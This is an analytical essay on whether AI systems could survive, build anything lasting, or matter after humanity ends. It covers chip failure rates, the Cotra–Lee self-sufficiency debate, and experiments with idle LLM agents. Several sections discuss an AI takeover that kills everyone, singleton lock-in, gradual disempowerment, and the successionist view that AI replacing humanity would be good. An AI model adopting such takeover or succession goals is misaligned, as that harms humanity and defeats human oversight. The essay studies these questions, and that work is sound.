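# AI Civilisations After Humanity: Whether They Would Survive, Build Anything Lasting, or Matter

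## What it would mean for AI to outlive humanity

A *successor civilisation* is a population of AI systems that continues to exist, produce things and make decisions after humanity has ended. None exists, and perhaps none ever will. People have written about the idea for more than a century and a half, and they mainly disagree about whether AI systems could keep themselves running without help, what they would build, how long it would last, and whether any of it would matter once organic life was gone.

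The AI systems in question are *agents*, which choose and carry out a series of actions, usually with tools and a memory. A chess program left running on a laptop would not count, even if it outlasted its owner. The agents would also need an industry to sustain them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research organisation METR, proposed a test for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She defined *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems, together with the machines that power, repair and copy them, that could keep multiplying if every human died.

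### The idea before computers

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which applied Darwin's new theory to levers, watches and steamships and concluded that people were making their own successors. Butler thought machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, rather than let them die out, because machines could not reproduce without human help. If mankind ceased, he remarked, the machines would fare as badly as people would without any animals, or worse. Karel Čapek built the plot of his play *R.U.R.* (1920) on that dependence. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such stories, recounts how robots surround the last people on Earth, who have nothing to bargain with except the formula the robots need to make more of themselves. The physicist J. D. Bernal took humans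 and machines to be one lineage. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he had people swap their bodies for machinery, link their brains together and replace brain cells with synthetic parts, until the organic inheritance of life survived as a curious relic. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. In *Last and First Men* (1930), Olaf Stapledon imagined the Great Brains, minds that their makers grow from human tissue inside concrete turrets and that end up owning the Earth. Stapledon later acknowledged Bernal's influence, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*. Neither man was strictly writing about AI, since Bernal's minds start out human and Stapledon's are living tissue, but both asked what the replacements would do with themselves afterwards, which Butler had not.

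### How AI could come to be alone

A world with AI and no people could come about in roughly four ways. A catastrophe unrelated to AI could end humanity and leave AI systems running. AI systems could take over by force. Humanity could decline slowly while machines did more and more of its work. Or people could choose to hand over to AI.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts these futures by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. It deliberately leaves out human extinction through falling births. This classification suits the paper's purpose, which is prevention, but it is less useful for studying the aftermath, because two disasters with different culprits can leave the same power stations behind. The aftermath depends on which machines still run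 on the first day without people, what the AI systems know how to do then, and what they are trying to achieve.

AI systems would be least prepared to take over if humanity died in a catastrophe unrelated to AI. A plague does no direct damage to a power grid, so much of the equipment might survive, but the systems would inherit only the automation people had already installed. Planned Obsolescence points out that systems clever enough to run power plants through robots could still fail if people had kept doing that work by hand and the robots did not exist. In Joseph Kelleam's story "Rust" (1939), robots outlast humanity and try to build more of their kind before they corrode, but fail. A system that a company had trained to help its customers would still have whatever aims the training gave it, even though the customers were dead.

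AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also end themselves, so any still around a century after a hostile takeover must have had working machinery at the time or got it very quickly. They would also have acted together, or one of them would have beaten the rest. Either makes a *singleton* more likely, meaning a single decision-making power that no rival can overrule. Their goals would be whichever ones people had failed to correct. It is harder to judge how much knowledge they would have. The archives would be intact, but much industrial skill is tacit, meaning that workers have learned it through practice and never written it down. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, discuss tacit knowledge among the things that affect how soon machines could manage alone. Any sudden end to humanity would destroy the tacit knowledge that machines had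 not yet picked up.

If humanity declined slowly, machines would have time to take over its work. Low birth rates alone could cause such a decline. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, fits a curve to world fertility since 1960 and extends it for centuries. If the average settles at 1.35 children per woman, well under the 2.1 that keeps a population level, fewer than 10,000 people remain by about the year 3000. At 0.6, a figure he takes from South Korea, that point comes in 2434. Sixty-odd years of data are too few to support a forecast that long, and Dougan acknowledges that the population could fall and then recover, though he sets this possibility aside for lack of evidence. Still, the arithmetic illustrates a slow route to extinction, in which machines would replace missing workers over many generations and the last people would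 leave behind an economy that already needed very little human labour.

In the other version, people lose power because AI replaces them, whatever happens to birth rates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI replaces workers, they lose their wages, and then the consumer spending that guided what firms make disappears too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since the firms that gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing policy and opinion. Eventually people may be unable to afford land, energy or food in an economy that looks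 prosperous by the usual measures, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

On this route the AI systems inherit a working civilisation, with a culture that has already begun to adapt to them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread because machines reproduce it easily, and one can imagine a whole culture made of things like that. Such a process would end with goals that the incentives had rewarded but that nobody in particular had chosen.

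*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters because if progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those people would keep their bargaining power, and machines that later lost those workers would be back in the position Butler described.

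A chosen handover looks like the best case for the heirs, because founders with decades to prepare could supply tested machinery, well-ordered archives and carefully considered goals. *Successionism* is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was an early defender. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' arguments about AI risk, records the more modest argument that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so they could carry a human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died. But the founders might not all agree on the goals, and the handover might not be freely chosen. Bernal expected the decisive steps to come from a minority of scientists, perhaps a tenth of the population, whose own discoveries might push them into positions they would never have chosen. He thought that by the time everyone else noticed,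 it would be too late to object.

### Four senses of "lasting"

If the machines are still running ten thousand years after humanity is gone, whether their civilisation has lasted depends on what counts as lasting.

One way to judge whether AI has outlived humanity is by whether a population of AI systems survives. Like a forest that outlasts its trees, the population can last if it repairs or replaces its members faster than they fail. Part of it might spread beyond Earth by *self-replicating probe*, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination.

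Whether an AI civilisation survives may also depend on whether its goals do. A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues as a means to something else. A system whose final goal was to prove theorems would want electricity too, but only to prove theorems. A *maximiser* always chooses what it expects to yield the most of one measured quantity, such as theorems. A civilisation's instrumental goals can change without much consequence, but if its final goals change, it is arguably a different civilisation, even if the same factories are running. *Value drift* is a gradual, unchosen change in what a system or a population pursues, and small errors in copies of copies might be enough to cause it. *Lock-in* is the opposite, a state in which the goals that govern a civilisation are fixed for a very long time. A singleton would make lock-in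 easier, because no rival could force a change.

Works and traces, such as buildings, archives, or a layer of refined metal in the rock, are a third kind of thing that could survive. They can last without a living population or a goal, as long as they decay slowly.

The fourth is valuable achievements, for which there is no agreed measure. Many people would say that value depends on *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A sentient AI system would very likely be a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. If no AI system felt anything, some philosophers would still find value in AI discoveries and others would find none. This dispute is part of the debate over what makes a life meaningful. Animals could also survive humanity, so a world without people could still contain sentient beings.

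An AI civilisation could leave lasting objects, maintain its population, keep its goals, or achieve something worthwhile, and it could easily do some of these without the others. A stone monument on the Moon that nobody maintains would outlast its builders and everything they wanted. A factory on Earth whose robots forever do nothing but make bolts and use them to repair themselves and the factory would have a stable population and a constant goal, but it would be hard to name anything it had achieved. An achievement can also be worth having and leave no trace, like a piece of music that somebody plays once and nobody records.

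Stapledon's Great Brains care only about knowledge, but after destroying nearly all of the people who made them, they discover that they are no closer to it. Thousands of years of further research yield nothing. They eventually decide that minds like theirs can never reach full knowledge, because they lack the bodies and feelings that gave their makers an insight into value, and they begin designing the species that will supplant them. The goal survives, and the population gives up its place to serve it. Bernal would have thought it a mistake to hold on to the goal. In his view, beings who get what they want become different and then want something new, and they stagnate only when that process stops. By that standard, a civilisation whose goals never changed would have failed at what matters most, and value drift need not be a malfunction.

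### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed a world of this kind, so all the evidence is indirect.

Engineering forecasts list what would have to keep working for AI to survive without people, and estimate when machines could do it all. They are good at exposing dependencies that are easy to forget, but their dates are uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never come. Even a perfect forecast would cover only what AI systems could do to survive, not what else they would do.

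In small experiments, researchers leave language models, the systems behind chatbots, running with no task, or put many agents into a simulated town. Unlike thought experiments, these show how real systems behave. But the runs are short, people supply the power and hardware, and the models learned from human writing, so the results are weak evidence about systems that have been alone for a thousand years.

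The speed of light and the supply of usable energy limit what any civilisation can do. Because these limits hold whatever a civilisation wants, they are the firmest results available about the very far future. They are not evidence that any civilisation will come close to reaching them.

Dougan argues that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonising the galaxy. Because we do not, Dougan finds it plausible that machines remain tools and stop when their makers die out. But other explanations fit just as well, including that nobody else ever built such machines. The argument also assumes that consciousness is what makes machines spread, and a probe that mined asteroids and copied itself would not obviously need to feel anything.

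Philosophical argument is the only one of these methods that bears directly on whether a successor civilisation would be worth anything. It can show that a position contradicts itself or has implications its holder didn't expect. For example, someone who thinks value requires feeling has to say that a laboratory run by unfeeling AIs would have done nothing worthwhile even if it worked out the whole of physics. Some people will give up the view when they see this implication, and others will accept the implication and keep the view.

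## If every human died: could AI systems keep themselves running?

In the January 2026 post that defined self-sufficient AI, Cotra imagines a plague that kills every human in the first quarter of 2036. She thinks it more likely than not that AI systems could by then carry on alone, growing and evolving for centuries. She also thinks they might reach that point within five years of her post, though they clearly had not when she wrote it.

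A plague that killed every human would be hard for AI systems to survive because it would leave them no time to practise rebuilding their supply chain. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI system could be confident of succeeding only if it had already tried every step and seen it work.

Cotra separates staying alive from growing. To stay alive, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, chips and data centres. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains run out, they would have to build more power stations and make more chips, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines. They would also have to cope with their own industrial pollution and protect themselves from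 rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

### Power and cooling

Electricity would probably fail first. Data centres, which house the chips, usually draw power from a public grid. A coal-fired station would burn through the pile in its yard, and a gas-fired one depends on pipeline compressors that may be hundreds of miles away. Automatic controls run much of a modern grid from moment to moment, but when a fault shuts down a line or a generator, a crew often has to inspect, repair and restart it. Without crews, the faults would add up. Guesses at how long a grid would last range from two weeks to several months. Dams and wind farms might keep generating power for longer because they need no fuel, and a data centre's own diesel generators might add a few days.

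A power failure can end an AI system even if nothing in the data centre breaks. The system's files can last for years on an unpowered disk, but it can't run again until a robot that still has power turns the data centre back on. What happens in the first weeks therefore depends on how many power stations and substations already have robots that can do a repair crew's work. In 2026, people do nearly all of that work.

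Cooling fails when the power fails, or when a pump seizes or a filter clogs. Modern chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a sudden cooling failure would mostly stop the work without destroying the hardware. Years of running slightly too warm do more lasting damage. Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019, had thousands of GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. Cold air entered its cabinets from the bottom. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads Titan's survival curves as showing that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, above 90 per cent of the best-placed of these GPUs had survived, but only somewhat over 60 per cent of the worst-placed.

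### How fast the chips would go

Chips wear out even with good power and cooling, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do. If there are N0 chips on the day humanity ends, the number after t years is

N(t) = N0·e^((b−d)t)

where b is the number of new chips the systems build each year for every chip they have, d is the yearly rate at which they lose chips, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The population holds steady if b equals d, and it shrinks if b is smaller.

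AI Impacts gives a GPU a life of about five to seven years. Take six, and suppose a chip runs the same risk of failing every year however old it is. Then d is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If nobody builds any chips, b is zero, and 10 million chips fall to about 1.9 million after ten years and 67,000 after thirty. Half of them are gone in a little over four years. (The 10 million is only for illustration.)

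Newer evidence suggests that six years may be an underestimate. Data centres often retire GPUs that still work. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, three generations older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, along with used motherboards, processors and memory, and ran language models on it for a year. But they stress-tested the GPUs and rejected the weak ones before installation, provided 10 per cent more GPUs than they needed, and had people to look after the cluster.

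Titan left a much larger record. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed in one of the two main ways, through memory errors or by losing contact with their controlling processor, and the rest had no recorded failure. Taken at face value, about 4 per cent failed each year, a rate at which half of the 10 million chips would be lost in seventeen years. However, more than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's roughly 19,200 slots, so the operators seem to have removed several thousand before they failed, and some of those would have failed later. Many failures also came at around three and a half years, which doesn't fit a constant yearly risk. Titan ran for only seven years, so its record doesn't cover how GPUs fare at the age of twenty.

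Other figures are much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters. Many of those failures need repair by the vendor, which would no longer exist after the plague. If all the failures were permanent, d would be between 0.24 and 0.6. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's opinion that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. Goedecke traces this to what looks like a paid, anonymous interview, and contrasts it with Google's public claim to have eight-year-old AI chips still running at full load.

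The table applies each rate to the same 10 million chips, with no replacement.

| Basis for the loss rate | d per year | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's higher rate in *ReviveMoE*, every failure final | 0.60 | 25,000 | none |
| Three-year life, from Tom's Hardware | 0.33 | 360,000 | 450 |
| IBM's lower rate in *ReviveMoE*, every failure final | 0.24 | 910,000 | 7,500 |
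| Six-year life, from AI Impacts | 0.17 | 1.9 million | 67,000 |
| Titan's record in Min and colleagues, taken at face value | 0.04 | 6.7 million | 3 million |

Most of the failures that companies report are interruptions, which need not mean that a chip is dead. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 of Meta's GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or one per server every fourteen months. Faulty GPU computation caused only 7.4 per cent of them, and others came from software bugs or routine maintenance. *Leto* (2026) cites reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in a set of large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. It also cites a finding that Nvidia's newer H100 has uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often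 as the older A100, so the good record of older GPUs may not hold for the chips that a 2036 plague would leave behind.

Judging by Titan, a loss of somewhat more than 4 per cent a year looks plausible for maintained chips. Nobody has measured the rate for unmaintained chips, but it is surely higher.

### What replacing them would take

To keep 10 million chips running, the systems would have to make about 1.7 million replacements a year at AI Impacts' rate of loss, or 400,000 at Titan's. For comparison, Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centres in 2023.

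But the systems might not need to keep the number of chips steady. The equation assumes that production grows in step with the population, which wouldn't be true of a single surviving factory. If the factory made a fixed number of chips, B, every year, the population would shrink until yearly losses equalled B, then settle at B/d. A factory making 30,000 chips a year, no more than 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2023 figure, could support 180,000 chips indefinitely at the higher rate of loss and 750,000 at the lower one. So AI systems could survive with an industry far smaller than humanity's, as long as it kept producing chips.

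Without people, output would currently be zero. A later Planned Obsolescence post defines *adequacy* as the point at which machines can just barely produce something in a sector without human help, and notes that no major sector of the economy has ever reached it. If everyone left the farms, the tractors would stop and farm output would fall to zero, even though farming without machines would also be hopeless.

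Reaching adequacy once, in one factory, would not be enough either, because the factory wears out too. The same balance of building and loss applies to the lithography machines, the pumps, the trucks at the quartz mine and the robots that repair them all, and a shortage of any of these can reduce B to zero. AI Impacts stresses that only a few companies, located far apart, can do each step of chipmaking, and that rivals have found their expertise hard to copy. A working plant could stand idle because another plant, on a different continent, had lost a part that nobody knew how to make.

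AI Impacts concludes that an AI system which killed everybody would very likely doom itself. One objection the post considers is that the system might not care. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, but says that a system with no long-term goals would also have less reason to want humanity out of the way. If a plague killed everyone instead, motives would be irrelevant, but AI systems would still depend on human work.

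### Living on salvage

A comment under AI Impacts' post argues that it overstates the difficulties because it never considers them from the position of an AI trying to solve them. An AI could, for example, salvage abandoned hardware, which would be everywhere. It might start as a single system, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controlling two robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots brought back could run another copy of the AI, and the copies could control any new robots assembled from scrap. The system wouldn't need the grid because it would have its own solar power. Many home solar installations shut off when the grid goes down, but a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wire.

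This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI systems would be finished within months. Even someone convinced that the grid would fail within two weeks could accept that such a system might rebuild, slowly and with difficulty.

This scenario is optimistic about hardware, though. Cao and colleagues used sixteen V100s to run a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, which is much less capable than von Neumann was. At the V100's rated 300 watts, sixteen of them draw nearly 5 kilowatts, not counting the servers around them. Running them day and night would take about sixty household solar panels and a lot of batteries. Newer chips do far more work for the same power, and AI systems may need much less hardware by 2036, but one chip and one solar panel per mind is still optimistic. Starting with only two robots is also risky. Even if the averages are favourable, both could break before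 they finish a third, which would end the project.

The bigger limitation is that salvage never makes a new chip, so the total keeps falling. Suppose, to pick arbitrary figures, that there are 10 million chips to find and the systems need at least 10,000 to run the project. The stock would fall to 10,000 after 41 years at AI Impacts' rate of loss, and after about 170 years at Titan's, if chips that old kept failing at the same rate. The systems could extend this by keeping most of the chips switched off in a cool, dry place, provided they could keep finding working boards and power supplies for them. They could also settle for cruder chips than the best that humans made, as long as their software fitted on them. Salvage might therefore give the systems between a few decades and a century or more to learn to make chips.

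### The argument between Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Lee debated in 2026 how soon machines could do all of this. Cotra again puts self-sufficient AI at more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance it never happens. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and has seen promising machines take years longer than expected to spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about a small pavement delivery robot that seemed to work well and looked likely to be everywhere soon. The company that makes it has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why.

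Cotra and Lee disagree first about robot hands. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also a problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many ways at once, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing.

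Robots in 2026 give each of them some support. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), Figure AI's latest humanoid has fingertip sensors that detect a force of 3 grams, and the company's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 robot hours during an eleven-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina. This was real factory work, but it averaged less than four robot hours a day, and loading parts is a small fraction of what a car plant does. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, says its humanoids do precision assembly at a car-parts company with a success rate above 99 per cent and cycles as short as 13 seconds. At exactly 99 per cent, a robot working at that pace would make a mistake about every 22 minutes. That may be no trouble with people on the line, but without them another robot would have to notice and fix each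 mistake.

Lee cares just as much about repair. A human body can work for decades, and its cuts heal. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory isn't worth having, even if its hands are perfect. Its d in the equation is about 52 a year, so robots would have to spend an enormous share of their time fixing one another. Lee allows that this would matter less if AI systems needed only a thousand or so bodies, because they could keep repairing and replacing that many.

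Robot production is growing quickly. AGIBOT says it took about a year to go from its 1,000th humanoid to its 5,000th, then three months to reach its 10,000th. Industry-wide counts vary widely. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts shipments for the first half of 2026 at a little over 22,000, while 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as claiming more than 40,000 for China alone. Perhaps they define humanoids differently. Lee says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. But he would also want to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair, and shipment figures don't show how long the robots last.

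Factories already contain far more robots of other kinds. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), counts a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9 per cent, with more than 600,000 installed during the year. Those figures imply that about 190,000 robots left service, so for industrial robots b was roughly 0.13 and d roughly 0.04. People produced this growth. If they died, b would drop to zero, and d would rise as soon as the first robots needed servicing.

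The dispute over tacit knowledge matters most after a plague, because Lee's own example is very similar to one. He thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. She adds that AI systems may by then be so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure automation would be that profitable, because if staff aren't what limits a factory's output, replacing them saves little more than their salaries. Clara Collier, who moderated, answered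 that a lack of trained people does seem to hold back attempts to build chip factories in America.

Cotra's first reply works only for jobs already automated before the plague. Her second has a better chance if salvage can keep AI systems running for the decades that Lee thinks people would need. But Lee imagined a world where everyone outside the chip industry was still alive and farms, roads and power stations still worked. After a plague, AI systems would have to relearn those jobs too, and they would start with far less physical labour available.

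### How many people the machines still need

Self-sufficiency is all-or-nothing, so Cotra also asks how many people a given population of AI systems would still need. Her guess for today is tens of millions, and Lee agrees. She wants someone to map the whole production chain, from the mines to the data centres, and record which steps are done by people and which by robots. If her forecast is right, the number of people needed should fall over the next few years. She would also watch how fast robot hands improve.

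They disagree about how the number will fall. Cotra imagines AI directing a small group of unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces, alongside millions of robots, and asks whether a thousand such workers might be enough. Lee thinks AI could run a society through human bodies a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. But he thinks it would need vastly more than a thousand people, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered all over the world. If an essential mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He expects the cheapest arrangement for most jobs to be a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of the work and a person who does the rest, perhaps by carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor.

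If Lee is right, automation could go very far without making AI much more likely to survive a plague that killed everyone. A factory where machines do 99 per cent of the work produces nothing if the last 1 per cent is essential and nobody is left to do it. A steep fall in the number of human workers would show that Cotra's forecast was on track, but it would barely help AI systems survive until that number reached zero, or until robots could do the last workers' jobs, even badly.

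Cotra mentions one way AI systems could do without robots. Very capable systems might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves without ordinary mines or factories. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably work something out, but thinks it could take decades. There is no measured trend to extrapolate, so any estimate depends mostly on how quickly one expects greater intelligence to yield new technology.

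### How fast robots could build robots

If machines could do every job without humans, their numbers could grow quickly. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers, and networks of factories reproduce themselves, though no individual robot could. In the third, very small machines do the building.

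Forethought estimates the speed of the second stage in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its physical capital, so the capital could in principle copy itself in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under very capable AI might cut that to a year or less. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to between one and two years, and not having to pay for human thinking brings it back down to about a year. Forethought compares this with the six years the world's robot population most recently took to double.

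Doubling every year means that b − d is about 0.69. At that speed, a chip loss of 0.17 a year would be a nuisance but would not threaten survival. Growth would also speed up as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar suggest an eventual limit of days or weeks per doubling, because fruit flies and rats, which both have brains, can double their numbers in days and about six weeks respectively.

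Both methods measure machinery by its price, which hides the shortages that would matter most here. A sofa factory may be worth as much as a lithography plant but can't do its job, so an economy that could double its sofa output every year might still be unable to make a single chip. The note also assumes that people would help at the start. If a plague killed everyone, that first stage would be impossible, and what happened next would depend on how far the second stage had already progressed. Machines that inherited a complete network of automated factories could begin doubling almost at once, on Earth and perhaps later beyond it, while those that inherited the factories of 2026 would have to search for solar panels.

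## What language models do when given no task

A machine population with working power, chips and repair robots would still need something to do. Language models produce text only in response to text, so a model that receives no input does nothing. To keep one going without a user, a programmer has to build a loop that feeds the model's output back to it. Since 2025 several researchers have built such loops and told the models to do whatever they liked.

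### Szeider's eighteen runs

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six leading large language models (LLMs) of the time into a loop of this sort. Each run had ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent reasoned, used its tools and finished with a private note, which became the starting text of the next cycle. The agent could save information in a small database and send messages to the operator, the person hosting the run, who answered but didn't start conversations. It couldn't run code. In the opening instruction, Szeider told the agent that it had no external task and could "do what you want". He also described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had to choose what to explore, so doing nothing wasn't really an option.

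Each model had three runs. Across the eighteen runs, the models built projects in seven, experimented on their own thinking in four, and philosophised about their own nature in seven. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 built projects every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 divided their runs between experimenting on their own thinking and philosophising, while xAI's Grok 4 did each of the three activities once.

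Three runs per model is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If every run had a 7 in 18 chance of becoming a project, whatever the model, all six GPT-5 and o3 runs would become projects only about once in 290 tries. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the two models were singled out after the results were known. Szeider also kept the models' temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeat runs more alike. But Grok did something different in each run, even at a temperature of 0.

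One of o3's runs shows how far a project could get. The agent decided to build a store of knowledge and chose ant colonies as its topic. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers use a similar method to find routes. Simulated ants mark the routes that work, later ants prefer the marked ones, and the marks slowly evaporate. By the fifth cycle, the agent had proposed adding a repellent scent for bad routes and had outlined the algorithm. Its formula divides by 1 + τ^γ, where τ is the amount of repellent on a route and γ sets how strongly it repels. A route with no repellent has a divisor of 1, so it is not penalised.

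In the next two cycles the agent used a toy case with two routes to work out when the method would settle and when it would oscillate. It also connected the repellent to a known technique for steering learning systems away from hazards. It then planned a test in a simple grid world and wrote the program in Python. It could not run the program, so in the tenth cycle it traced the steps in text. It predicted that the repellent would greatly reduce failures, and it found four bugs. One was a possible division by zero, which it had earlier praised its formula for avoiding. The run ended before it fixed the bugs. Szeider calls the algorithm novel, but this run doesn't show whether it works.

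In one self-study run, a Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability. Instead, it started by rereading its notes about itself. It then switched to predicting broad categories of action, which are easier to get right.

None of the eighteen agents asked for more capabilities, tried to persist beyond its session, or complained about its tools or its interrupted existence. This is mildly reassuring to anyone who expects an idle AI to grab resources, but the agents had no way to copy themselves. They also had little reason to plan for an end, because the instruction printed in Szeider's paper describes one cycle following another and doesn't mention one.

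### What the models reported about experience

After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as mature human consciousness). GPT-5, o3 and Grok rated themselves 1 on average, Opus 5.3, and Gemini and Sonnet 8.3. Szeider then gave each history to the other models and asked the same question, so each model rated itself based on a history another model had written. Grok's average rose to 9.3 when it received Sonnet's histories. Across all the histories, the correlation between the models' ratings was only 0.23.

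A follow-up test makes such reports look even less dependable. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes four models trying to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The models rated how unpleasant the situation was on a scale from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that did nothing except return a message saying it had reset their processing. Using it lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A tool that only reported normal operation had little effect. The models may have written what fitted the reset message without any inner change, or the message may have changed some inner state, as a placebo can in a person. Szeider says behaviour alone can't show which happened.

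Newer models' answers also change with what they have read. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the 2026 model of that name put its chance of being a moral patient at 41 per cent, then at 15 to 35 per cent after seeing a draft of its own system card and other internal documents. Even if a successor civilisation's archives were full of sincere-sounding reports of joy, those reports alone would not settle whether its machines were conscious.

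### Two copies in conversation

Szeider's agents could write to a person, but in tests for the system card of Claude Opus 4, the document published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic left two copies of the model with only each other to talk to. It gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity or similar themes, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space in place of sentences. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

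Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that the conversations tend to slide into, and says it did not intentionally train the model for it. The model also entered this state within fifty turns in about 13 per cent of tests that gave it a specific job or role. One plausible reason is that each copy's only input is the other's words, so a slight shared leaning towards warmth and philosophy grows with every exchange.

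When Anthropic allowed the two copies to end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase began. An endless exchange of thanks would therefore require that they had no way to stop. Later training may also have weakened the tendency towards spiritual conversation. *Section 5*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with two earlier Claude models.

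### Repetition and idleness

Other models left alone have produced much duller work. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to set its own tasks, use files and keep a long-term memory. Over several unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and multiple programs for identifying perfect and square numbers. These are common programming exercises in the text that such models learn from.

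The agent also repeatedly set itself the same task, often because of memory failures. Sometimes it forgot to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, so the next run began by proposing the same task again. Storing the task, action and outcome together produced the most varied work. When encouraged to explore, the agent opened files but often got stuck rereading the same ones. The study is qualitative and covers one small model, so it provides little evidence of how common these failures are.

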